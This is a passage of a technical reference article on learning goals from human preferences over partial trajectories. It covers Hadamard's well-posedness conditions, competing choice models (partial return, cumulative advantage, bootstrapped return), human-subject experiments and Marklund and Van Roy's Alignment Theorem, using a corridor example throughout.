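# Preferences over partial trajectories: when learning from them is a well-posed problem

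## Trajectories, preferences and the three conditions for a well-posed problem

Preference learning gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. A person compares many pairs of short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm searches for a numerical measure of success that would make those picks likely, then for a way of behaving that scores well on it. Engineers use the method when a goal is easy for people to recognise but hard to specify. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) mentions uses ranging from robotics to the fine-tuning of large language models.

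The theory behind the method draws on two older subjects. Decision theory studies which patterns of preference are consistent enough to be represented by assigning a number to each option. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can find behaviour that earns a high total reward over time.

The designer wants the person's ranking of whole futures, including uncertain ones, but the person can only compare short clips. As Marklund and Van Roy (2024) explain in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, an infinite run, let alone a probability distribution over infinite runs, holds too much for anybody to take in. Some theory therefore has to connect the comparisons of clips to the ranking of whole futures.

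### A corridor with a treasure

A small example, adapted from a grid in Marklund and Van Roy's paper, helps define the terms. A robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and moves one cell left or right at a time. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the run ends when the robot reaches a treasure in cell 4. There is a wall at the left end, so trying to move left from cell 0 uses a step but leaves the robot in place. The person wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

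A *state* s is everything in the present situation that affects what can happen next; in the corridor it is the cell number. An *action* a is something the agent can do in that state, here move left or right. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Moves in the corridor never fail, so every P is 0 or 1. A *reward* r(s, a) is a number attached to a single step, here −1 for each step before the treasure. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

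That assumption often fails. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a language model talking with a user, where the user's next message may depend on everything the two have written so far. In such cases we work with the *history* hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₜ), which is everything that has happened from the start of the run up to time t. (If the agent sees only part of the state, observations replace states.) A *trajectory* τ is the history of a complete run. A *partial trajectory*, or segment, h = (s₀, a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ) may begin at any point in a run, and the process would continue after its last state.

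A *policy* gives the probability of each action, written π(a | s) if it depends only on the state and π(a | hₜ) if it depends on the history. A policy and an environment together produce a *lottery*, a probability distribution over trajectories. D_π(h) is the lottery that results from starting with h and following π from there. Suppose the robot chooses each move by tossing a fair coin. Starting from cell 1, it walks straight to the treasure with probability 1/8 and wastes at least one move with probability 7/8.

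The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The *value function* averages that sum over everything that might happen:

V_π(s) = the expected value of Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) when the run starts in s and follows π

Under the coin-tossing policy the value of cell 1 is −18, since the robot needs 18 steps on average. The best policy always goes right and needs 3. Writing V∗(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s, the corridor has these optimal values:

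| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V∗ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum of rewards may diverge for runs that never end, so Marklund and Van Roy multiply the reward at time t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, and compare lotteries as γ approaches 1.

The last quantity from reinforcement learning grades a single action. Let Q∗(s, a) be the expected return from taking a in s and behaving optimally afterwards:

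Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′), with the sum over all s′

The *advantage* is Δ∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In cell 2, going right has advantage 0. Going left gives Q∗ = −1 + (−3) = −4, and the value of the cell is −2, so the advantage is −2. This is the reward lost by taking one step the wrong way and one step back.

Now take two segments, both starting in cell 1:

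- A: 1 → 0
- B: 1 → 2 → 3

A takes one step and stops at the wall, while B takes two and stops next to the treasure. The definitions so far don't determine which is better. That depends on whether "better" refers only to what happens within the clip or also to what is left to do afterwards. It may also depend on what the person believes about the corridor, since someone who has never seen the left-hand wall might think there is a way through.

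### Preferences and noisy choices

We write ℓ ≽ ℓ′ when the person finds lottery ℓ at least as good as lottery ℓ′, ℓ ≻ ℓ′ when the preference is strict, and ℓ ∼ ℓ′ when the person is indifferent. For preferences over segments, we add a subscript, as in h ≽ₛ h′. Most of the theory assumes that ≽ is a *total preorder*. "Total" means that the person can compare any two lotteries, even if they are indifferent between them. A preorder is also transitive, which means that if ℓ ≽ ℓ′ and ℓ′ ≽ ℓ″, then ℓ ≽ ℓ″. Real people sometimes violate both requirements, but without them there may be no well-defined best option.

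Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider preferences over lotteries as well as trajectories because a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't settle choices between gambles. For example, knowing that someone prefers x to y and y to z doesn't tell us whether they prefer y to a coin toss between x and z. An agent in an uncertain environment faces such choices all the time. Under the further conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, one number per trajectory reproduces the person's ranking of every lottery.

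Defining the best policy does not require those numbers or any reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy π *optimal* if D_π(hₜ) ≽ D_π′(hₜ) for every policy π′ and every history hₜ that can arise in the environment with non-zero probability. When a reward expresses the preferences, this matches the usual definition, under which an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every such history.

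The data are humbler. Each record is a triple (h, h′, y), with y = 1 if the person chose h and y = 0 if the person chose h′. People who are nearly indifferent may answer the same question differently on another day, so a learner needs the probability p(h, h′) that the person chooses h over h′. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a very weak assumption, that p(h, h′) exceeds one half exactly when h ≻ₛ h′. With endless repetitions of every question this would do. To learn from fewer answers researchers usually assume more, and the usual assumption is the *logit choice model*, also called the Bradley-Terry model:

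p(h, h′) = σ(f(h) − f(h′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here f(h) is a score for the segment. Two segments with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a segment that leads by 1 is chosen 73 per cent of the time and one that leads by 2 is chosen 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore treats the frequency of mistakes as a measure of how strong the preference is. That is a substantial claim about human psychology, since a person may also make a mistake because a clip is confusing, and the formula doesn't distinguish such mistakes from those due to a weak preference.

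Fitting works backwards from choices to scores. The algorithm adjusts the reward function (and any other ingredient of f) to make

−Σ [ y log p(h, h′) + (1 − y) log p(h′, h) ]

as small as possible over the records, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as the model allows. If people pick one segment over another 73 times in 100, the best-fitting difference in score for that pair alone is about 1. If they pick it 100 times in 100, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Once the reward is in hand, an ordinary reinforcement learning method computes a policy with a high expected return.

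The choice of f remains open. Marklund and Van Roy credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with popularizing the sum of rewards within the segment as the score, but they argue for a different one. In the corridor example, the disagreement is about A and B.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

A pipeline that turns choices into a policy will nearly always output something, whether or not the output answers a sensible question. Mathematicians have a standard test for whether a question is sensible, which goes back to Jacques Hadamard. He worked on the partial differential equations of physics and wanted to know which accompanying data make such an equation a proper problem. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics*, Hadamard (1915) calls such a problem "correctly set" and explains the phrase by analogy with algebra, where a linear problem with as many conditions as unknowns has exactly one solution,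 exceptional cases aside. He also warns that problems whose results an infinitesimal initial error would overturn "can have no meaning in their applications".

In the modern definition, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, reports that Hadamard's 1902 paper named only existence and uniqueness, that his later work stressed continuity, and that Richard Courant first stated all three conditions together. *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge* (2005) also says that Hadamard's own definition had two conditions. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008) traces his concern with small errors further back, to an 1898 memoir on shortest paths over curved surfaces, where the slightest change in initial direction can alter the whole later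 course of a path.

Hadamard's best-known example uses Laplace's equation, which describes, among other things, a steady temperature. The data prescribed along a line are a ripple of height 1/n, with n waves in every stretch of length 2π. At distance y from the line, the ripple in the solution has height cosh(ny)/n. For n = 10, the data deviate from zero by at most 0.1, while the ripple in the solution at distance 1 reaches a height of about 1,100. A solution exists and is unique, but it is useless if the measurements contain an error of 0.1.

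Preference learning is an *inverse problem*, a kind of problem in which such trouble is common. Inverse problems ask for the cause behind an observed effect. Here, the learner sees only a person's choices and must infer the goal that helped cause them. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) applies the same three conditions to inverse problems in general. Almasy explains that inferring a cause from its effect is hard because information is lost in going from cause to effect. Two causes may have exactly the same effect, as when two reward functions imply identical choice probabilities. Noise may produce an observation that no cause could produce on its own, as when a person chooses h over h′, h′ over h″ and h″ over h, which no scoring of segments can reproduce without error. Two very different causes may also have nearly the same effect, as when two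 goals agree closely on every clip in the data but diverge over a full run.

*Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) already applies the conditions outside physics, using them to diagnose faulty inference from social data. Li argues that physical problems are well behaved because of conservation laws, and that social problems have nothing comparable, so researchers must supply the constraints themselves. The same seems true of human choices, where the logit model is such a constraint. But Li's paper also shows how easily the conditions are confused. In one example, the task is to recover four unknowns in a model of supply and demand from two estimated numbers. Li classifies this as a failure of existence, but it is a failure of uniqueness, because infinitely many solutions fit.

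To avoid that sort of confusion, each condition needs its own question about preferences. The matching of questions to conditions below, and the order it gives the theory, are this reference's own and don't come from the preference-learning literature.

| Condition | Question about preferences |
|---|---|
| Existence | Given the person's preferences over lotteries, is there an optimal policy? |
| Uniqueness | Do the comparisons determine the person's goal, up to harmless differences? |
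| Stability | Do small errors in the data lead to only a small loss for the person? |

The translation is looser than Hadamard's original in two ways. It does not require a single best policy, since having two equally good ones does no harm. It also allows reward functions to differ in harmless ways, such as by a constant added to the utility of every trajectory, which leaves every preference unchanged.

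Stability concerns the loss, not the policy itself. Suppose the corridor had a treasure at each end, one worth 10 and the other 10.01, with the robot halfway between them. An error of 0.02 in the estimate of either value could send the robot in the opposite direction. The policy would change completely, but the person would lose only 0.01. Requiring policies to vary continuously with the data would rule out this harmless case.

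A problem can have a unique solution and still be unstable, as the logit model shows. If a person picks one segment 99 times in 100, the estimated score difference is 4.6. If they pick it 999 times in 1,000, the estimate is 6.9. The frequency has risen by only 0.9 percentage points, but the estimate has risen by 2.3. Near an even split, the same change in frequency moves the estimate by less than 0.04. The estimate is unique in both cases, but it needs far better data when the choices are nearly unanimous. Li makes the corresponding point about systems of linear equations, where the condition number bounds how much a relative error in the data can grow in the solution. A system can have exactly one solution and a condition number so large that the solution is useless in practice.

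### What "consistency" means

Authors in this field use "consistency" for at least three properties, so a reader moving between papers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

Colaço Carr and colleagues call a preference consistent if ℓ ≽ ℓ′ implies αℓ + (1 − α)m ≽ αℓ′ + (1 − α)m, for every third lottery m and every α strictly between 0 and 1. This report calls that condition *weak independence*. Under it, mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses a preference, but it can turn a strict preference into indifference. For example, someone who cares more about avoiding any chance of a particular disaster than about anything else might prefer a short route to a long one, but be indifferent between them once both carry the same chance of the disaster. Full *independence*, which they call convexity, rules out this change to indifference by requiring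 the implication to hold in both directions.

*Dynamic consistency* holds if a person still prefers the same plan when the time comes to carry it out. A person violates it if they first want the robot to move right from cell 3 but would rather it turned back once it gets there.

Marklund and Van Roy use "consistent" to describe a link between preferences over segments and preferences over lotteries. They require the person to rank segments exactly as they rank the futures they imagine following them. This report uses their alternative term, *alignment*, which has a much narrower meaning here than in debates about AI safety. Finally, statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the truth as the data grow; this report says instead that the estimator "converges".

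## What a choice between two partial trajectories expresses

A person might pick segment A, which ends at the wall, over segment B, which ends next to the treasure, for any of several reasons. The rule for computing the score f(h) in the logit model reflects an assumption about those reasons, and researchers have proposed three main rules.

### Partial return

The simplest rule adds up the rewards within the clip:

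f(h) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), with the sum over the steps of h

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this rule to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips lasting one or two seconds, and the agent trained on the learned rewards while they made more comparisons. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

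Christiano and colleagues modified the logit model by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This caps the probability of any choice at 95 per cent, so a single careless answer can't force a drastic change to the learned rewards.

The rule requires the person to recognise good and bad events when they happen, but not to predict what will happen next. The instructions to the raters were consistent with this: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Raters of Atari clips were also told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

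In the corridor, A has a partial return of −1 and B has −2, so the logit model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person chooses A. This is an odd prediction for someone who wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly, since B scores worse only because it is longer and each step has a reward of −1. Designers usually compare clips of equal length, which removes this problem but leaves another. If the robot in A pushes against the wall once more (1 → 0 → 0), both clips score −2, and the model predicts that the person is as likely to choose walking into a wall as walking to the treasure. Similarly, if the only reward in chess is for winning, all clips that stop before the end of the game tie.

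### Cumulative advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. Their rule adds up the advantages of the actions:

f(h) = Σ Δ∗(sₜ, aₜ)

They work with the negative of this sum, which they call *regret*. The sum itself is zero for a clip without mistakes and negative for any other. A contains one mistake, with an advantage of −2, and B contains none, so the probability of choosing A falls to 0.12.

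One of their illustrations shows that the two rules can rank the same clips in opposite orders. In the first clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, so the first clip has the higher partial return. If the escape was the best available manoeuvre and the approach to the wall was a mistake, the second clip has the higher cumulative advantage. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

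This rule assumes much more knowledge. To score a clip correctly, a person must know, or at least behave as if they knew, what the best continuation is worth from every state in the clip. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise in a domain will be worse at telling good decisions from bad ones. Marklund and Van Roy add that people often want an AI system because they can't work out the best decision themselves.

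### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy's own proposal keeps the rewards in the clip and adds an estimate of what comes afterwards:

f(h) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₙ)

Here sₙ is the state in which the clip ends, and V is the person's value function. In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapped" describes a calculation that uses an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed. Knox and colleagues had briefly tried the rule with the optimal values V∗ in an appendix. Marklund and Van Roy allow any V, so the person needs some estimate of future reward, but it doesn't have to be correct.

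For someone who knows the corridor, A scores −1 + (−4) = −5 and B scores −2 + (−1) = −3. The difference is −2, so the probability of choosing A is again 0.12.

Someone else might want the same thing but believe that a robot going left from cell 0 wraps round to the treasure in cell 4. This person would think the values of cells 0 to 4 are −1, −2, −2, −1 and 0. The bootstrapped return of A becomes −1 + (−1) = −2, while B's stays at −3. Under the same false belief, the cumulative advantages are 0 for A and −1 for B, because stepping left now looks like the quickest route.

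| Rule | Knows the corridor: A, B | Probability of choosing A | Believes it wraps round: A, B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1, −2 | 0.73 | −1, −2 | 0.73 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2, 0 | 0.12 | 0, −1 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return | −5, −3 | 0.12 | −2, −3 | 0.73 |

The right-hand column shows why a single pair of clips reveals so little. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, they may be ignoring the future or mistaken about it, and either would produce the same frequency. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if people follow the bootstrapped return, comparisons of many other pairs can separate the goal from the belief (see the next section).

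### When the rules agree

The table also shows cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return giving the same probabilities, although the scores themselves differ. This follows from a short calculation. If actions have certain outcomes, then Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(sₜ₊₁), and the advantage of a step is

Δ∗(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(sₜ₊₁) − V∗(sₜ)

When we add up the steps of a clip, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive:

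Σ Δ∗(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(sₙ) − V∗(s₀)

Cumulative advantage is partial return plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. Bootstrapped return with correct values leaves out the start state's value. The logit model uses only the difference between two scores, so any term that is the same for both partial trajectories cancels.

If both clips start in the same state, as A and B do in cell 1, V∗(s₀) cancels, and cumulative advantage gives the same choice probabilities as bootstrapped return with correct values. If both clips end in the same state, V(sₙ) cancels, and bootstrapped return gives the same probabilities as partial return for any V, even a badly mistaken one. If the clips share both start and end states, all three rules give the same probabilities. Knox and colleagues point out the special case in which two clips start in the same state and both run to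 the end of the task, where no further reward is possible.

When two clips are equally long, any constant added to the reward of every step cancels under partial return and bootstrapped return, so comparing the clips can't reveal that constant. Equal length doesn't cancel either of the value terms.

When two partial trajectories start in different states, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return can rank them differently, even for a person who knows everything about the environment. For example, one robot steps away from the treasure (3 → 2) and another steps towards it from the far end (0 → 1). Both have a partial return of −1. Bootstrapped return is higher for the first robot (−3 against −4), because it is still closer to the treasure despite its mistake. Cumulative advantage is higher for the second (0 against −2), because it made the right move. Either preference is reasonable, since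 one person may be judging where the robot ended up and another how well it behaved, and the question "Which do you prefer?" doesn't specify which to judge.

Random outcomes add a further difference. The advantage of an action depends on the average over all the states it might lead to, whereas a clip shows only the state that it did lead to. The gap between them is luck:

luckₜ = V∗(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V∗(s′), with the sum over all s′

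Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(sₙ) − V∗(s₀) = Σ Δ∗(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ luckₜ

Knox and colleagues mention buying a lottery ticket as an example. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 1/1,000. One clip shows somebody buying a ticket and winning, and the other shows the same person keeping their money. Nothing more can happen after either clip, so the winning clip's partial return and bootstrapped return are both 99, and people who follow either of those rules almost always choose it. Its cumulative advantage is only −0.9, the average net return from buying a ticket, so people who follow that rule choose it 29 per cent of the time. The rules can therefore disagree even when two clips start in the same state and no further reward is possible after either.

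*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the left-hand side of the last equation as a separate rule, the *change in expected return*. It measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of the clip than at the start, including any change due to luck. Without randomness, it equals cumulative advantage.

These distinctions all matter less in the most familiar use of preference learning, where people compare two answers by a language model to the same prompt. If the algorithm treats each answer as a single action that ends the task, both clips start from the same state and nothing follows them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that the differences between the rules then effectively disappear. The differences would matter again in a conversation of many turns, where a reply may be good because it makes the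 next exchange go well.

### Which rule people follow

Some of the evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip comes from Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the racing game Enduro. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and an agent trained on their choices did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's score. Their robot experiments can't show this about people, because a program answered the 1,400 comparisons, always picking the clip with the higher true reward. Robots trained on rewards learned from those answers slightly outperformed robots trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Marklund and Van Roy take this as a sign that people's choices reflect anticipated rewards, but beliefs about the future can't have influenced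 the program's answers.

Knox and colleagues tested this directly with subjects recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Subjects earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. After practising, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed subjects who had misunderstood the task, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

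They then measured how well each rule predicted the answers, using the average of the loss that reward learning minimises. Tossing a coin gives 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and cumulative advantage gave 0.57. A loss of 0.57 means that the model assigned the actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under partial return. So cumulative advantage did better, but neither rule predicted people's choices very well. (Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, as subjects could also answer "same", and even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on those answers.)

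In a second test, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that choices don't depend on partial return alone, but weaker evidence for cumulative advantage in particular, because the test combined the values of the start and end states into one number. Subjects who considered only the van's final position could have produced a similar correlation.

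Knox and colleagues also divided the data into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward function from each under each rule. With small sets, the learner that assumed cumulative advantage reached near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed partial return. With large sets, both always reached it. The comparison, if anything, favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the learner that assumed it. Without that batch, that learner drove worse than a van moving at random.

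These subjects had all learned the grid's rewards and rules before they answered, so the study provides little evidence about people with false beliefs. For such people, what a learner should conclude depends most on whether their choices express cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turned the problem round. If an algorithm assumes a particular rule, perhaps its designers can get people to follow it. They tried three interventions in a similar delivery game:

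- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This needs the true reward, so it is a test of principle and not something a designer could do in practice.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two scores, then asked for preferences in the same game. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then gave preferences in a different game with a spaceship.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for cumulative advantage was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

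A variant of the last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Its question for the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| Intervention | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Did answers fit the target rule better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Score on display | Cumulative advantage | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
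| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Cumulative advantage | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Cumulative advantage | 10 / 10 | No |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| New question | Cumulative advantage | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |
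| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |
| New question, random tunnels | Cumulative advantage | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant |

Most of the interventions also led to better policies. The clearest exception was training people in partial return within the same game, where the learned rewards did worse than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return itself, which leaves some features of the reward undetermined no matter how faithfully people follow it.

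Two things may explain why subjects trained in cumulative advantage did not carry it over to the spaceship game. They reported more trouble concentrating, and calculating regret by hand is tiring. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already fitted cumulative advantage more closely than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. This closer fit supports Knox and colleagues' earlier finding.

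I would not lean hard on the p-values from the smaller groups.

The tests compare individual answers, but fifty answers from one person are not independent. Both clips in a pair also started in the same state, so in the games without tunnels, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return with correct values predict the same choices. Only the tunnel experiment could separate them, and its result was confusing because the question aimed at the change in expected return moved answers significantly towards cumulative advantage instead.

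Still, the experiments suggest that a choice does not directly reveal a person's goal. Subjects who had learned the same rewards gave different answers when the screen, the training or a few words of the question changed. A data set of comparisons should therefore include the exact question and instructions, because the learner has to interpret these too.

### Methods that learn a policy directly

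Partial return has remained popular partly because it is easy to compute. Cumulative advantage is harder to use for learning rewards, because each adjustment to the reward changes the optimal values, and the algorithm has to solve the whole decision problem again to recompute them. Knox and colleagues avoided this by approximating these values from a set of policies prepared in advance.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) offers a neater solution, which skips the reward altogether. It uses *maximum entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the optimal policy has a simple form:

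π∗(a | s) = exp(Δ∗(s, a) / α)

The advantage here includes the bonus. Taking logarithms gives Δ∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s), so the policy already contains all the advantages. The score of a clip becomes

f(h) = α Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

with later steps discounted if necessary. The algorithm puts this score into the logit model and adjusts the policy until the observed choices are as probable as possible. In the corridor, take α = 1 and a policy that goes right with probability 0.9 in every cell. A scores log 0.1 = −2.3 and B scores 2 log 0.9 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.11 for choosing A. That is very close to the 0.12 that cumulative advantage predicted earlier, so this policy would fit the choices of someone who knows the corridor quite well.

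The method needs only the kind of fitting that any classifier uses, without a reward model or a separate stage of reinforcement learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on it for both reasons, and because of the criticism of partial return. But the method also inherits the demanding assumption about what people know, and a policy transfers less well than a reward to a changed environment. If somebody opened a passage through the left-hand wall, a reward of −1 per step would still describe the goal, but a policy of going right would send the robot the long way round from cell 0.

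Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also learn a policy without a reward model, but they doubt that people know the optimal policy well enough to judge regret. They assume instead that people can predict how the agent they are watching will carry on. Their score is

f(h) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ⁻¹ Q_ref(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), with the sum over all steps but the last

where Q_ref is the expected return from taking the last action and then following the policy that produced the clip. People may misjudge this quantity by a limited amount. If outcomes are certain, the score is a bootstrapped return in which V is the value of the current policy.

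The policy the person imagines makes a large difference. Suppose the clips come from the coin-tossing robot and the person imagines that robot continuing, without discounting. It needs 20 steps on average from cell 0 and 8 from cell 3, so A scores −1 − 20 = −21 and B scores −2 − 8 = −10. The person still prefers B, but should now choose A only about once in 60,000 times, compared with 12 times in 100 if they imagine a perfect robot taking over. A learner that is wrong about the imagined policy will therefore misestimate the strength of the preference, even when it gets the direction right.

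The algorithm works in rounds:

1. The current policy produces a batch of runs, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of equal length.
2. It draws pairs of segments, giving more weight to early ones, and several people compare each pair.
3. The share of people who chose the first segment estimates the choice probability. Applying the logistic function backwards turns this share into an estimated difference in score.
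4. The algorithm uses these differences to estimate how much better a slightly changed policy would do. It reweights each pair by how much more or less likely the changed policy would be to take the same actions, and then moves the policy in the direction of improvement.

Step 3 needs care when a panel is unanimous, because no finite difference fits its choices and any implementation must cap the difference. In the coin-tossing example, nearly every panel would be unanimous.

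Assmus and colleagues report that SP3O beat other methods without a reward model in most of their tests on simulated robots and language models, and that its lead grew as tasks got longer. They also found that segments can be too short or too long. Short segments plausibly do worse because more of the score depends on people's guesses about the future. Long segments plausibly do worse because the reweighting in step 4 multiplies many probability ratios, whose product can vary wildly.

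### Short clips or whole runs

A designer who doesn't trust any of the rules can try to make the choice between them irrelevant by asking for preferences over full trajectories, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does for this reason. Once a run is over, the value of its end state is zero, so bootstrapped return reduces to partial return, and false beliefs about what comes next can't affect the preference. If the runs also start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, cumulative advantage ranks them the same way. The argument requires that the run has really ended, because if the video merely stops at a time limit, viewers may still imagine how the run would have continued.

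Comparing whole trajectories takes a lot of human time. Christiano and colleagues, who used clips, collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments with whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as many hours. They found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per second of video. A choice between two hour-long runs gives only one comparison and doesn't show which of the many decisions in the runs led to the preference. Assmus and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where nobody could sensibly compare trips lasting several hours.

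Very short clips also cause problems. Raters need some time to understand any clip, however short, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which viewing time had begun to grow in proportion to length. Comparing single frames gave much worse results than the same number of comparisons between clips. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

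Comparing clips that end in the same state is a possible compromise. The value of the end state cancels, as it does for complete runs, and the clips can stay short. Such pairs are easy to find in a small grid, but two clips from a video game or a real road almost never end in exactly the same situation. The designer would have to settle for similar endings and hope that people value them about equally.

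## From preferences over partial trajectories to long-run goals

In principle, a learner doesn't need pairs of clips that end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy prove an Alignment Theorem for people who judge each clip by the future they imagine after it. How these people compare clips reveals their long-run goals, even if the future they imagine is badly wrong.

### Two rankings and the link between them

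The theorem relates two of a person's rankings. The first, ≽, ranks lotteries over infinite trajectories and represents the person's goal, which nobody can observe directly. The second, ≽ₛ, ranks partial trajectories, and the person's choices give evidence about it.

Infinite trajectories need a rule for comparing sums that may never settle. Write v_γ(ℓ) for the expected discounted return of a lottery, that is, the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). A reward function r *expresses* ≽ if, for all lotteries ℓ and ℓ′,

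ℓ ≽ ℓ′ exactly when lim [v_γ(ℓ) − v_γ(ℓ′)] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1

The corridor fits this setting if the robot stays in cell 4 forever once it arrives, with a reward of 0 per step. A run that arrives after three steps beats one that arrives after five, because the difference in discounted return approaches 2. Both beat a run that never arrives, and in that case the difference grows without bound. So the criterion ranks runs by average reward per step first, and arriving earlier matters only when the averages tie. Marklund and Van Roy consider only lotteries in which the share of time spent in each state converges.

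They then make two assumptions. The first, the *reward axiom*, is that some reward function expresses ≽. They don't derive it from simpler conditions on preferences, because they want to concentrate on the link between the rankings.

The *alignment axiom* supplies the link. The person has in mind some policy π and some transition probabilities P, which need not be the real ones. Let D_π,P(h) be the lottery that begins with h and continues as the person imagines. Then for all partial trajectories h and h′,

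h ≽ₛ h′ exactly when D_π,P(h) ≽ D_π,P(h′)

The imagined process must also have a single stationary distribution, which means the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. Marklund and Van Roy interpret this as a belief that no clip affects the future forever.

Given both axioms, the theorem has two parts:

1. Some reward function r and value function V express ≽ₛ, in the sense that the person prefers whichever clip has the higher bootstrapped return.
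2. In every pair (r, V) that expresses ≽ₛ, the reward r also expresses ≽.

A learner needs the second part. The learner can fit any r and V that account for the choices, discard V, and give r to an agent that knows the environment better than the person does.

### Why the goal survives false beliefs

Let r∗ be a reward that expresses ≽, and let r̄ be the average reward per step in the future the person imagines. The proof uses the *relative reward*, r̃(s, a) = r∗(s, a) − r̄, and the *relative value* Ṽ(s), the expected sum of relative rewards when the imagined process starts in s. Ṽ is finite because subtracting r̄ removes the part of the reward that would otherwise accumulate without bound.

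1. Subtracting r̄ from every step lowers the discounted return of every lottery by the same amount, r̄/(1 − γ). The differences between lotteries don't change.
2. The run D_π,P(h) consists of the clip and what follows it. As γ approaches 1, its expected relative return approaches Σ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + Ṽ(sₙ), which is a bootstrapped return.
3. By the alignment axiom, the person therefore prefers the clip with the higher bootstrapped return under r̃ and Ṽ. That proves the first part.
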